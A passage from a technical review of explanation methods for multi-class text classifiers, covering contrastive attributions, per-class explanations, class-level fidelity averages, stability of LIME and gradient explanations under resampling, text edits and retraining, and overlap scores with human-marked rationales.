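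p(class) = e^s(class) / (e^s(gold) + e^s(acquisition) + e^s(other))

A text gets scores of 2, 1 and 0. It contains the word "company", which adds 1 to the scores for "gold" and "acquisition" and nothing to "other". Deleting the word has this effect:

| | Gold | Acquisition | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with "company" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability with "company" | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Score without "company" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
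| Probability without "company" | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |

Removing "company" lowers the probability of "gold" by 0.089, but only because the score for "other" rises relative to the score for "gold". "Gold" scores one point higher than "acquisition" with or without the word. Under a removal test, "company" would still count as a reason for choosing "gold".

A contrastive attribution measures a word's effect on the difference between two classes' scores. For "gold" rather than "acquisition", the attribution of "company" is (2 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 0. For "gold" rather than "other", it is (2 − 0) − (1 − 0) = 1. Both are correct, because the word separates "gold" from "other" but not from "acquisition". An explanation of the probability of "gold" mixes these two comparisons.

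If the classifier had only the classes "gold" and "acquisition", their probabilities would be 0.731 and 0.269 with or without the word, since a two-class softmax depends only on the difference between the scores.

Negative weights are ambiguous too. If another word adds 1 only to the score for "acquisition", deleting it from the original text raises the probability of "gold" from 0.665 to 0.787. LIME would give that word a negative weight for "gold", even though the word doesn't affect the score for "gold".

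### Document 9 explained twice

Kiefer and colleagues also show topicLIME's explanation of document 9 for the correct class, "acquisition". It uses the same two groups of words as the one for "gold":

| Group | Weight for "gold" | Weight for "acquisition" |
|---|---|---|
| "gold", "consortium", "mining" and four others | 0.383 | −0.099 |
| "sold", "acquisition" | −0.086 | 0.302 |

The signs are opposite, as they would be with two classes, but the sizes don't match. If topicLIME used the same copies for every class, a group's weights over all 52 classes would sum to zero, because the probabilities sum to 1. The first group's two weights sum to 0.284, so its weights for the other 50 classes would sum to −0.284. In the surrogate model, deleting this group lowers the probability of "gold" by 38 percentage points and raises that of "acquisition" by only 10. The list for "gold" alone doesn't show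 which classes gain the rest. Kiefer and colleagues' correction method, SemanticPush, uses both lists and generates corrections for both classes.

Subtracting one column from the other roughly explains why the classifier chose "gold" rather than "acquisition". The difference is 0.482 for the first group and −0.388 for the second. The explanation is rough because these are effects on probabilities, which also depend on the other classes. In the three-class example, deleting "company" narrows the gap between the probabilities of "gold" and "acquisition" from 0.420 to 0.364, so subtraction would give the word 0.056 instead of zero.

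### Explaining one class against another

In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) developed a contrastive method for explaining neural text classifiers. In their terms, borrowed from the theory of explanation, the fact is the class the classifier chose and the foil is another class it could have chosen. They argue that people usually explain why a fact occurred rather than a foil, and leave out causes common to both. For example, someone explaining why a company hired one applicant rather than another won't mention that the person hired had applied, since both had.

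The last layer of such a classifier typically holds one row of weights, w, for each class. It multiplies that row by h, the row of numbers that represents the text inside the network, to get the class's score. Jacovi and colleagues subtract the foil's weights from the fact's:

u = w(fact) − w(foil)

They then keep only the part of h that lies along u. Everything they discard adds the same amount to both scores, as "company" does. To find out how much a word or a more abstract feature matters, they remove it and measure the change in the fact's share of the two probabilities:

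δ = p(fact) / (p(fact) + p(foil)) − q(fact) / (q(fact) + q(foil))

Here p stands for the probabilities before the removal and q for those after it. For "company", with "acquisition" as the foil, both shares are 0.731 and δ is zero. The formula uses only the output probabilities, so it could also work for a classifier whose internals are hidden.

Jacovi and colleagues first planted artificial clues in the training data to separate particular classes, and confirmed that the method ranked those clues highest. They then applied it to a three-class task in which RoBERTa classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Earlier research had shown that such models tend to predict "follows" when the two sentences share their main words. Removing information about this overlap gave a δ of 0.433 with "neutral" as the foil and 0.006 with "contradicts".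 The model was therefore using shared words to rule out "neutral" but hardly at all to rule out "contradicts". A single weight for "follows" can't show this difference.

The foil mattered just as much in a task with 27 classes, where RoBERTa predicted people's professions from short biographies. When the model predicted "paralegal", masking names and pronouns lowered the share for "paralegal" by an average of 10.5 percentage points against "attorney", but by only 0.02 against "composer". About 90% of the paralegals in the data were women, compared with 38% of the attorneys. The model was apparently using gender to separate two professions with otherwise similar biographies, which the comparison with "composer" alone would not have shown.

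Other explainers can be adapted in the same way. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, did this for two gradient methods and for erasure, which removes one word at a time. Their contrastive erasure score is the calculation used for "company" above:

S(word) = [s(fact) − s(fact without the word)] − [s(foil) − s(foil without the word)]

"Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations" studies next-word prediction, where every word in the vocabulary is a possible class. GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The word "dog" helps explain why it predicts "barking" rather than "crying", while "stop" helps explain why it predicts "barking" rather than "walking".

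In a user study, ten graduate students saw a text and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation. With explanations from a gradient method, they were right 64.0% of the time, and the contrastive version raised this to 65.6%. With erasure, the contrastive version raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.6%. The gains were small, and the test suited contrastive explanations because the task was to choose between two words.

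Rules can also be contrastive. Cesarini and colleagues describe Foil Trees, a 2018 method that trains small decision trees around one document to find the rules that would put that document in the foil class.

### Does the alternative change the list much?

The strongest evidence that contrastive explanations may make little difference comes from Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*. They explained the predicted class's score and, separately, the difference between that score and the foil's, then compared how the two explanations ranked the words. On two collections of positive and negative texts, the correlation between the rankings was above 0.99, as expected with two classes.

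They then used biographies from five medical professions and encyclopedia abstracts about eight classes of animals. They trained three sizes of three language models on each collection, with these rank correlations:

| Model | Five professions (small, base, large) | Eight animal classes (small, base, large) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.90, 0.88, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.76, 0.74, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.70, 0.86 |
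| T5 | 0.38, 0.48, 0.62 | 0.68, 0.79, 0.54 |

A contrastive explanation is nearly the same as an ordinary one for RoBERTa, but often quite different for T5. The number of classes doesn't explain the pattern, because the correlation between the two kinds of explanation was higher with eight classes than with five for six of the nine models. Similarity between classes is a more likely cause, since a nurse's biography shares more vocabulary with a physician's than an article about a bird shares with one about a mollusc.

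These results are compatible with Jacovi and colleagues'. A rank correlation covers every word in the text, so it can be high even if the top few words change places. In one biography of a nurse, which Eberle and colleagues picked by hand, "worked" ranked highest in the ordinary explanation and "abortion" in the contrastive one. They also found that the two kinds of explanation differed more when the model was less certain of its prediction. This matters for correction during training, because people are often asked about those documents.

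Eberle and colleagues also asked people to mark the words that showed a person's profession, with and without a named alternative. People marked about four words with an alternative and eight without one. In a surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only when physician wasn't named as the alternative, presumably because physicians have one too. But the models' ordinary and contrastive explanations agreed about equally well with the human choices. Eberle and colleagues caution that the results could differ for collections with hundreds of closely related classes. Reuters R52, with 52 classes, falls between those collections and the ones they studied.

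### Separate reasons for every class

A contrastive explanation needs a foil, and the user may not know which one to choose. An explainer can instead give reasons for every class. Users can run LIME once per class, but *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduces AIM, a neural network that computes all the explanations together. For each document, AIM produces a table of weights with a row for each word and a column for each class. It learns from the whole training collection. LIME makes altered copies of a document by deleting words at random, whereas AIM uses a second network that learns which altered copies are most informative.

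For each class, AIM adds up the weights of the words present in a copy, then applies softmax to the totals. Adding the same amount to a word's weight for every class would not change the result, so only the differences between classes affect the fit. Subtracting one class's column of weights from another's therefore gives a contrastive explanation directly, without the distortion that comes from subtracting effects on probabilities. Vo and colleagues report that AIM's explanations are more faithful than those of comparable earlier methods. One weakness is that AIM learns only from the class the classifier picks for each copy. If deleting a word lowers the winning probability from 0.90 to 0.60 but the same class still wins, AIM gets no information about the drop from that copy.

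*Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (Moradi and Samwald, 2020) explains predictions by finding words and combinations of words that are strongly associated with each predicted class. One classifier sorted questions into 50 types. It labelled "What singer's theme song was When the Moon Comes Over the Mountain?" as a question about a mountain, when the correct class was person. The explanation lists "mountain" with a strength of 0.666 for the mountain class and "when" with 0.661 for the date class. A user can see that the two classes are almost tied and that neither word is a good reason for choosing its class. However, the strengths come from patterns across the whole collection, so they don't show that the classifier relied on these words in this question.

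*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) builds an explanation for each class into the classifier itself. The network outputs class probabilities and, for each class, a weight between 0 and 1 for every word. During training, it also classifies two altered versions of each text, one with the low-weight words faded out and one with the high-weight words faded out. Training adjusts the weights so that the network still predicts the right class from the first version but not from the second.

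Brinner and Zarrieß tested the network on film reviews in two classes and on abstracts of biology papers that address one or more of ten hypotheses. They measured how highly each method ranked the words that humans had marked, using the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better). The new network scored 0.567 on the reviews and 0.445 on the abstracts. Four earlier networks that highlight one set of words for all classes scored between 0.458 and 0.516 on the reviews, better than LIME and four other post-hoc methods. On the abstracts they scored only 0.258 to 0.287, and every post-hoc method except LIME beat them.

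CAR, an older network that does give separate reasons for each class, scored below those four on the reviews (0.384) but above them on the abstracts (0.314). This supports the idea that separate reasons help when there are more classes. The comparison isn't clean, though, because some of the abstracts belong to several classes, which makes a single set of reasons especially unsuitable. The four networks also classified the abstracts less accurately than a standard classifier, so some of their poor highlights may come from poor classification.

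### Do explanations get worse as classes are added?

No published study seems to have varied the number of classes while keeping the documents, the type of classifier and the explainer the same. An experimenter could do this by merging Reuters' 52 classes into broader ones, retraining the classifier after each merge, and explaining its predictions on the same test documents.

Comparisons between collections show no clear decline in explanation quality as the number of classes grows. In Kiefer's experiments with XGBoost, LIME's R² was almost identical on the 52-class Reuters collection and the four-class AG News, and lower on the 20-class collection. Moradi and Samwald measured how often an explanation pointed to the class the classifier had chosen. LIME's explanations did so for 83.2% of text messages (two classes), 84.0% of film-review phrases (five classes) and 85.9% of questions (50 classes).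 But the texts also differ in length, subject and difficulty, any of which could hide an effect of the number of classes.

The meaning of a score can also change with the number of classes. Random guesses would match the classifier half the time with two equally common classes, but only 2% of the time with 50. If the classifier assigns 90% of documents to one class, an explainer that always predicts that class will match the classifier 90% of the time without explaining any of its decisions.

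### Averages can hide classes

Moradi and Samwald also score each class separately:

fidelity(c) = documents that both classifier and explanation assign to c / documents that the classifier assigns to c

An explainer that always points to the largest class scores 1 for that class and 0 for all the others, which makes the problem obvious. The formula groups documents by the class the classifier chose, which is the sensible rule for tests of faithfulness, so LIME's list for document 9 counts towards "gold", the class it explains. Grouping by the correct class would count it towards "acquisition" instead.

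A macro-average averages such scores within each class first and then across the classes. Suppose a removal test gives an average of 0.50 for 900 documents classified as "earnings", 0.10 for 60 classified as "trade", and 0.10 for 40 classified as "gold". The average over documents is 0.46, which makes the explanations look mostly good. The macro-average is 0.23, because explanations for two of the three classes are poor.

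Reuters R52 is similarly uneven. Its ten largest classes contain 7,857 of its 9,100 documents, and the other 42 average about 30 each. Kiefer and colleagues used only the ten largest in their correction experiments because of this imbalance. They macro-average the classifier's accuracy score but average the explanation scores over documents, so larger classes still count for more in the explanation scores.

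In a macro-average, a class with eight test documents counts as much as one with 900, even though a few odd explanations can change the smaller class's score a lot. Scores for individual classes are therefore more informative when reported with the number of test documents in each class.

Some classes are also harder to explain than others, and an average over all classes can hide the difference. In Eberle and colleagues' study, the models' explanations agreed with human choices much less for physicians than for the other four professions. Every dentist's biography contained a specialised word such as "dental", while "medical" and "medicine" appeared in only half of the physicians' biographies.

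Low scores for a class can also come from the test itself. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, studied classifiers of time series, such as sensor readings, and found that removal tests worked well for some classes and poorly for others. They suggest this happens because classifiers associate the replacement values with particular classes. If a classifier links zeros with one class, replacing important readings with zeros can strengthen a prediction of that class, so a correct explanation can get a low score.

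Baer and colleagues didn't test text, but something similar could happen with text classifiers. A classifier may give an empty text a probability of 0.40 for "earnings" and 0.01 for "gold" because "earnings" is so common in the training data. If it gives one document 0.95 for "earnings" and another 0.95 for "gold", deleting every word lowers the first probability by 0.55 and the second by 0.94. Raw removal scores therefore can't be compared directly between classes, just as they can't between models.

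To account for such differences, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average score:

adjusted score = average score − α · Δ

Δ = (1 / (C(C − 1))) · Σ |score(i) − score(j)|, summed over all pairs of classes

C is the number of classes, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. In their example, explanations for one of two classes score a perfect 1 and those for the other score 0. The average of 0.5 looks moderately good, but Δ is also 0.5, so the adjusted score with α = 1 is zero.

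The penalty is much less effective with many classes. If 51 of Reuters' 52 classes score 0.50 and the last scores 0, Δ is only 0.01. The adjusted score would barely reflect that the explanations for one class are worthless, while a list of all 52 scores would show it.

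## How much does an explanation change when the document and the classifier barely do?

Two explanations of almost the same prediction can differ because the explainer drew different random samples, someone reworded the document slightly, or a developer retrained the classifier. If LIME gives two different word lists for document 9 and nothing else has changed, the difference must come from LIME's random sampling. After a rewording or retraining, the classifier may be computing something slightly different, so a different list could be correct. Experimenters therefore test each cause separately, and they need a measure of how much two lists differ.

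### Measuring the difference between two lists

The Jaccard index compares which words are on the lists and ignores their order:

J(A, B) = words on both lists / words on at least one list

Two lists of five words that share four of them have a Jaccard index of 4/6, or 0.67.

Rank correlation compares the order. In Spearman's version, n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's ranks on the two lists:

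ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the words are in the same order on both lists, and −1 means the order is reversed. The formula requires both lists to contain the same words, which is a problem when an edit has replaced one of them.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) handles different words and also takes account of order. It compares the top word on each list, then the top two, then the top three and so on, and gives the early comparisons more weight:

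RBO = (1 − p) Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · (shared words in the top i) / i + pᵈ · (shared words in the top d) / d

The sum runs from i = 1 to d, the length of the lists. The user chooses p between 0 and 1, and a small p concentrates the weight at the top of the lists. With p = 0.5, two lists whose first words differ can't score above 0.5.

The local Lipschitz ratio, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, relates the change in the explanation to the change in the document:

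L(x) = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over documents x′ close to x

Here e(x) is the row of attributions for document x, and the bars stand for distance. If moving the input by 0.1 moves the attributions by 0.5, the ratio is 5. This ratio works well for images and tables of numbers. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, point out that text is hard to measure this directly. There is no obvious distance between "gets" and "becomes", for example, and in a TF-IDF row they are as unrelated as any other two words. Most text studies therefore compare lists.

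### One example, several verdicts

*The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024) gives LIME's explanations for a short message from someone who loves dogs and wishes their own were more helpful at tennis. One edited version replaces only "play" with "toy". Another also replaces "love" with "adore", "helpful" with "useful" and "fetching" with "fetches". The predicted class stays the same.

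| Rank | Original | One word replaced | Four words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dogs | tennis | tennis |
| 2 | balls | dogs | dogs |
| 3 | helpful | balls | balls |
| 4 | fetching | love | adore |
| 5 | love | fetching | useful |
| 6 | play | toy | toy |
| 7 | tennis | helpful | wish |
| 8 | wish | wish | fetches |

Compared with the original list, the two edited lists get these scores:

| Measure | One word replaced | Four words replaced |
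|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, all eight words | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Jaccard, top three words | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spearman, shared words only | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

Suppose an experimenter calls an explanation unstable if its similarity to the original is below 0.5. After the one-word edit, LIME's explanation is stable by the Jaccard index over all eight words but unstable by RBO with p = 0.5. The Jaccard index is high because seven of the eight words remain. RBO is low because "tennis" rose from seventh place to first as its weight went from 0.04 to 3.04. Spearman's correlation is higher after the four-word edit than after the one-word edit, because it leaves out every word that the edit replaced.

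Exact matching causes another problem. If "adore" counted as the same word as "love", and likewise for the other three replacements, the Jaccard index over all eight words would be 1 for both edits.

The choice of similarity measure can decide the outcome of a study. Burger, Walter and Le searched for text edits that would push the similarity between LIME's original and new explanations below a threshold, using each measure in turn to guide the search. On descriptions of medical symptoms, with a threshold of 50%, the search succeeded for 98% of texts under the Jaccard index, 24% under RBO with p = 0.5, and 8% under RBO with p = 0.9. A follow-up, *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025), gave partial credit when a replacement was similar in meaning to the original word. The Jaccard figure fell from 98% to 8%, while RBO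 with p = 0.5 stayed at 24%. Nearly all the instability measured with the Jaccard index therefore came from counting near-synonyms as new words. The partial credit may be too generous, though, because it relies on word vectors, which often place words with opposite meanings close together.

A success rate also doesn't show how many edits the search needed. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) argues that an explainer is less stable if fewer replacements can change its output by a given amount. By that standard, the one-word edit to the message about dogs is the more worrying of the two.

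### Running the explainer again

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's weights settle as it uses more altered copies of the document, but their proof can't show whether the default of 5,000 is enough. The number of copies it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so a document with twice as many distinct words needs about 500 times as many copies. The requirement also includes a factor of e^(10/ν²), where ν is the width of LIME's neighbourhood, and this factor is about 10⁶⁹ at the default width of 0.25. The number of copies actually needed is almost certainly far lower, because the proof has to cover the worst case, but only experiments can show what it is.

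Burger and colleagues (2023) tested LIME on three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT) and three collections: film reviews of about 230 words in two classes, symptom descriptions of about 29 words in 21 classes, and tweets of about 11 words in two classes. They varied the number of altered copies of each document between 1,000 and 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one from 5,000 copies. The average similarity was 71.5% for reviews, 84% for symptoms and 82% for tweets. Some of these runs used far fewer copies than the default, so two default runs would probably agree more closely.

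They also measured how many of the top words reappeared when they ran LIME again on an unchanged document. Averaged over the three models, 83% of the top five words reappeared for reviews, 83% of the top three for symptoms, and 90% of the top two for tweets. So for a typical review, about one of the five words a user sees would be different the next time.

Teso and Kersting dealt with this in their experiments on CAIPI, their method for learning from corrected explanations, by running LIME ten times on each prediction and keeping the k words it picked most often. This works well for words that are clearly ahead, but less well when two words are close. Suppose k is five, four words appear in every run, and the fifth is always one of two others. If the more likely of the two has a 90% chance of appearing in each run, the count over ten runs selects the other only about 0.1% of the time, with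 ties broken at random. If that chance is 60%, the count selects the less likely word about 27% of the time, compared with 40% for a single run.

Ten runs also take ten times as much computation. With LIME's default settings, that means 50,000 calls to the classifier for each explanation. Fitting a single surrogate to all 50,000 copies would take about as much computation and, unlike a vote, would also give steadier weights. Neither approach corrects errors that every run shares, such as those from a poorly chosen neighbourhood width, or reduces the variation from retraining.

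### Editing the document

Burger and colleagues developed XAIFooler in 2023, an attack that searches for small edits to a document that change LIME's explanation as much as possible. It leaves the top words of the explanation alone and sorts the other words by how much the prediction changes when each one is removed. It then tries to replace each word in that order with one of similar meaning and the same part of speech. It keeps a replacement if the explanation moves further from the original, as measured by RBO, and the predicted class stays the same. It may replace up to a tenth of the words, or up to three words in a short text.

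In one symptom description, XAIFooler changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The edits were unrelated to the patient's complaint of joint pain, but the word "joint" fell from third place to eleventh in the explanation's ranking.

This table gives the share of top words that survived, averaged over the three language models. "Random edits" replaces randomly chosen words with randomly chosen near neighbours.

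| Collection | No edit, LIME run again | Random edits | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (top five) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Symptoms (top three) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Tweets (top two) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

On reviews and symptoms, random edits changed the top words barely more than rerunning LIME did. A study that compared only the explanations before and after an edit would have mistaken what was mostly sampling noise for an effect of the edit. XAIFooler changed the top words more, but it searches for the worst case, so its results show what an attacker could achieve, not the effect of innocent rewording. Random edits changed the explanations of tweets much more, probably because replacing three words can change more than a quarter of an 11-word text.

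Some of the extra change may not come from LIME. XAIFooler only requires the predicted class to stay the same. The classifier's probability for that class could fall from 0.95 to 0.55, and a faithful explanation should then change. This is a particular concern with many classes, because an edit can bring another class's probability close to that of the predicted class without changing the prediction. The edits can also alter the meaning. In the message about dogs, "i toy tennis" isn't English, and a classifier might reasonably process it differently from "i play tennis". A stricter test would accept only edits that barely change any class's probability.

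### Retraining the classifier

Training a neural network involves random choices, typically the order of the training documents and the starting values of any new layers. The software generates these choices from a number called the random seed. Two developers who use the same data and settings but different seeds get different classifiers, usually with about the same accuracy.

Changing a model's training seed can affect explanations more than the explainer's own sampling does. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compares the two effects for models trained on data from four online courses. Attributions varied widely between five models that differed only in their seed. They varied much less between five runs of the explainer on one model, and hardly at all for two of the courses. However, the data were records of student behaviour, not text, and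 the explainer was not LIME.

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested how retraining changes explanations of text classifiers. They used four pretrained language models and four document collections, with two, two, three and 28 classes. For each of the 16 combinations, they trained two classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top of the language model. The two classifiers agreed on 88% to 98% of test documents. Zafar and colleagues explained up to 1,000 documents per collection, kept those on which the classifiers agreed, and compared the top quarter of the words in the two classifiers' explanations.

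One of these documents was a film critic's sentence that both classifiers labelled positive. The plain gradient method listed "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie" for one classifier. For the other, it listed "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and two fragments of "deftly". Only "at" and "yarn" appear on both lists, so the Jaccard index is 0.20.

The averages over all 16 combinations were higher. Zafar and colleagues also compared each trained classifier with one whose top layers still had random values:

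| Explainer | Jaccard, two trained classifiers | Jaccard, trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several copies of the input with random noise added. Two random selections of a quarter of the words would have a Jaccard index of about 0.14, so the explanations of the two trained classifiers had a lot in common. But a Jaccard index of 0.65 still means that about a fifth of the words on one list are missing from the other. Kernel SHAP and SmoothGrad also use random sampling, so part of the difference between their explanations of the two classifiers comes from the explainer rather than retraining.

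More classes did not make explanations less stable in this study. Kernel SHAP's explanations were most stable on the collection with 28 classes, all professions (0.72 on average), and least stable on financial news headlines in three classes (0.58). The collections also differ in length and subject, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

Other experiments found less agreement. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) reports Jaccard indices of 0.33 to 0.44 between the explanations of four classifiers with different starting values, using an explainer based on attention weights. A training method designed to make explanations more robust raised the indices to between 0.41 and 0.56. Agreement also depends on the explainer. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), the method ALTI gave more similar explanations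 across ten BERT models than gradient methods did. In *More Than Words* (2021), scoring whole sentences instead of words made explanations more stable across retraining in 8 of 12 comparisons.

Two classifiers are a small sample. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 classifiers for each dataset, changing only the random seed. They kept only the classifiers with statistically equivalent accuracy, and only the texts to which all of those classifiers gave the same label. Their explainer, layer-wise relevance propagation, traces the output back through the network without random sampling, so any variation in the explanations came from training. They measured stability by correlating each classifier's attributions with the average attributions of the others.

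Loncour and colleagues built an artificial task in which every sentence in one class contained "John" and every sentence in the other contained "James". The explanations were almost perfectly stable. They then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class, and stability for that class fell to about 0.7. An explanation that lists words from the sentence can't give weight to a missing word, so the weight has to go to words that don't matter. A catch-all class such as "other" in a multi-class task could have the same problem.

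Stability also differed between real tasks. Explanations were more stable for scientific abstracts than for French press articles. The classifiers told astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts with 99.8% accuracy, and news articles from opinion articles with about 96%. Loncour and colleagues suggest that vocabulary separates the two sciences more clearly than it separates news from opinion, but they note that the texts also differ in length and language. All of their tasks have two classes.

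Simple classifiers may avoid explanations that vary with the random seed. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, compared a French language model with a logistic regression on the same news-and-opinion task. The language model's explanations varied with the seed. The logistic regression reached the same solution every time it was trained, so its explanations were identical, but it was slightly less accurate than the language model.

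That result holds only while the training data stay the same. No published experiment seems to have measured how much a text classifier's word lists change when it is trained on a few more labelled documents, although every round of interactive training adds such documents.

### Is a more stable explanation a better one?

The earlier example of a program that always highlights the first five words shows that stability can't be the only goal. The plain gradient method is a less extreme case. In Zafar and colleagues' comparison with untrained classifiers, its explanations of a trained classifier overlapped about as much with those of an untrained one (0.69) as with those of another trained one (0.68). Much of its stability must therefore come from something other than what the classifiers had learned about the task, such as the pretrained language model they shared. Kernel SHAP was about as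 stable between trained classifiers, but its overlap with the untrained one was only 0.29. It is the better explainer by this test, because its explanations change when the classifier changes substantially.

Researchers disagree about whether explanations should stay the same after retraining. Zafar and colleagues start from Sundararajan and colleagues' principle that two classifiers should get the same attributions if they give the same output for every possible input. Bogaert and colleagues mention the objection that two different procedures can reach the same answer, in which case explanations of how they work should differ.

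In practice, retrained classifiers don't meet the condition. Suppose "gold" and "bullion" always occur together in the training documents. One classifier may rely on "gold" and another on "bullion". They agree on every such document, and LIME's lists for them differ, but both lists are faithful. The classifiers would disagree about a text that contains only one of the words. Classifiers that agree on 88% to 98% of test documents, as in Zafar and colleagues' experiment, could easily differ in this way.

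Low overlap after retraining therefore doesn't prove that the explainer is bad, but it does mean that a single list describes one particular classifier and may not describe what other accurate classifiers would use. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, 2025) recommends box plots that show how much each word's attribution varies between retrained classifiers. A user could then see that "gold" matters in all of them and "bullion" only in some.

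A stability score also depends on both the classifier and the explainer. For example, in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, InceptionV3 scored as the most stable of three chest X-ray networks with one explainer, while DenseNet201 did with another.

### Separating the effect of a correction from ordinary variation

In active learning, a classifier trains in rounds and chooses which documents a person should label next. If the person also corrects its explanations, the developer retrains it on the new label and the correction together. Suppose an editor strikes out "gold" in the explanation of document 9, and the word is missing from the next explanation of that document. The correction may have removed it, but so may the new label, a different random seed or LIME's sampling.

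To tell whether a human correction improved the explanations, an experimenter has to retrain the classifier without the correction and see how much the explanations change anyway. Suppose that before the correction, explanations contain 40% of the words that people marked as reasons, and after it they contain 46%. If five retrainings without the correction give 41%, 43%, 44%, 46% and 47%, the rise is no evidence that the correction helped. If they all give values between 39% and 41%, the correction probably helped.

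For a fair comparison, the two versions must differ only in the correction. Both should start from the same labelled documents and receive the same new labels. If a method turns each correction into extra training documents, the uncorrected version should get an equal number of ordinary ones, since more data can improve a classifier by itself. A small difference in an early round can also lead the two classifiers to select different documents for labelling, which makes their training data differ even more.

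Changing the seed may not change a logistic regression at all, which would make any effect of a correction look reliable. The experimenter has to vary the data instead, for example by repeating the whole procedure with different starting documents. LIME's noise is easier to reduce. Deleting the same words from the document before and after a correction removes much of the random difference between the two explanations, and a vote over ten runs also helps.

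Averaging over many test documents cancels most of the sampling noise, because LIME draws new copies for each document, but it can't make up for having retrained only once. All the explanations after a retraining describe the same classifier, and if that classifier happens to rely on unusual words, many of the explanations will be affected together.

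## Do the highlighted words match human reasons, and do they help people?

The 40% and 46% in the retraining example are plausibility scores. They measure how closely the words in an explanation match a gold standard, the set of words treated as the right reasons. Either people mark those words or another model supplies them, and both sources have serious limits.

### Scoring the overlap

Suppose the gold standard for a report about a company purchase is "sold", "acquisition", "consortium" and "pay", and an explanation lists "sold", "acquisition", "consortium" and "year". Precision is the share of the explanation's words that are in the gold standard, here 3/4. Recall is the share of the gold standard's words that are in the explanation, also 3/4. F1 combines them:

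F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.75 too. If the explanation also listed "unit" and "western", recall would stay at 0.75, but precision would fall to 0.50 and F1 to 0.60.

Kiefer uses recall, averaged over N test documents, under the name explanatory accuracy:

explanatory accuracy = (1/N) Σ |GS(xᵢ) ∩ e(xᵢ)| / |GS(xᵢ)|

GS(xᵢ) is the set of gold-standard words in document i, e(xᵢ) is the set of words in its explanation, and the bars give the number of words in a set. The report about the company purchase scores 3/4 = 0.75. An explanation that listed every word in the document would score 1, so Kiefer gives each explanation only as many words as the gold standard has.

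How good 0.75 is depends on the length of the document. If the report has 40 distinct words, four words chosen at random would score 0.10 on average, and only about one random choice in 630 would include three or more of the right words. In a text with eight distinct words, random choice would score 0.50. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

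The explanation and the gold standard agree on a word if both include it or both leave it out. In the 40-word report they agree on 38 words, or 0.95, and chance agreement is 0.82, so kappa is 0.72. In the eight-word text they agree on six words, or 0.75, and chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is 0.50. F1 is 0.75 in both cases, which is why Brandl and Eberle (2024) prefer kappa in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. Kappa is still a lenient measure. A program that picked random nouns would probably beat chance without any information about the classifier, because gold standards rarely contain "the" or "of".

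Some scores use a cutoff. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that counts an explanation as a match only if its Jaccard index with the gold standard reaches a threshold such as 0.5. One borderline word can then decide the result. If the explanation and the gold standard each have four words, sharing three gives 3/5 = 0.60, a match, but sharing two gives 2/6 = 0.33, a miss.

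Explanatory accuracy also ignores the weights and their signs. LIME's list for document 9 includes "acquisition" as evidence against the class "gold". If an editor had marked "acquisition" as a reason for the correct class, the formula would count the word as found, even though the classifier had drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Words marked by people

Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, built an early gold standard from human annotations. They took 100 messages from each of the medicine and electronics groups of 20 Newsgroups, and asked two physicians and two electrical engineers to highlight the words without which a reader could not recognise the main topic. The benchmark gives more weight to words that more experts chose.

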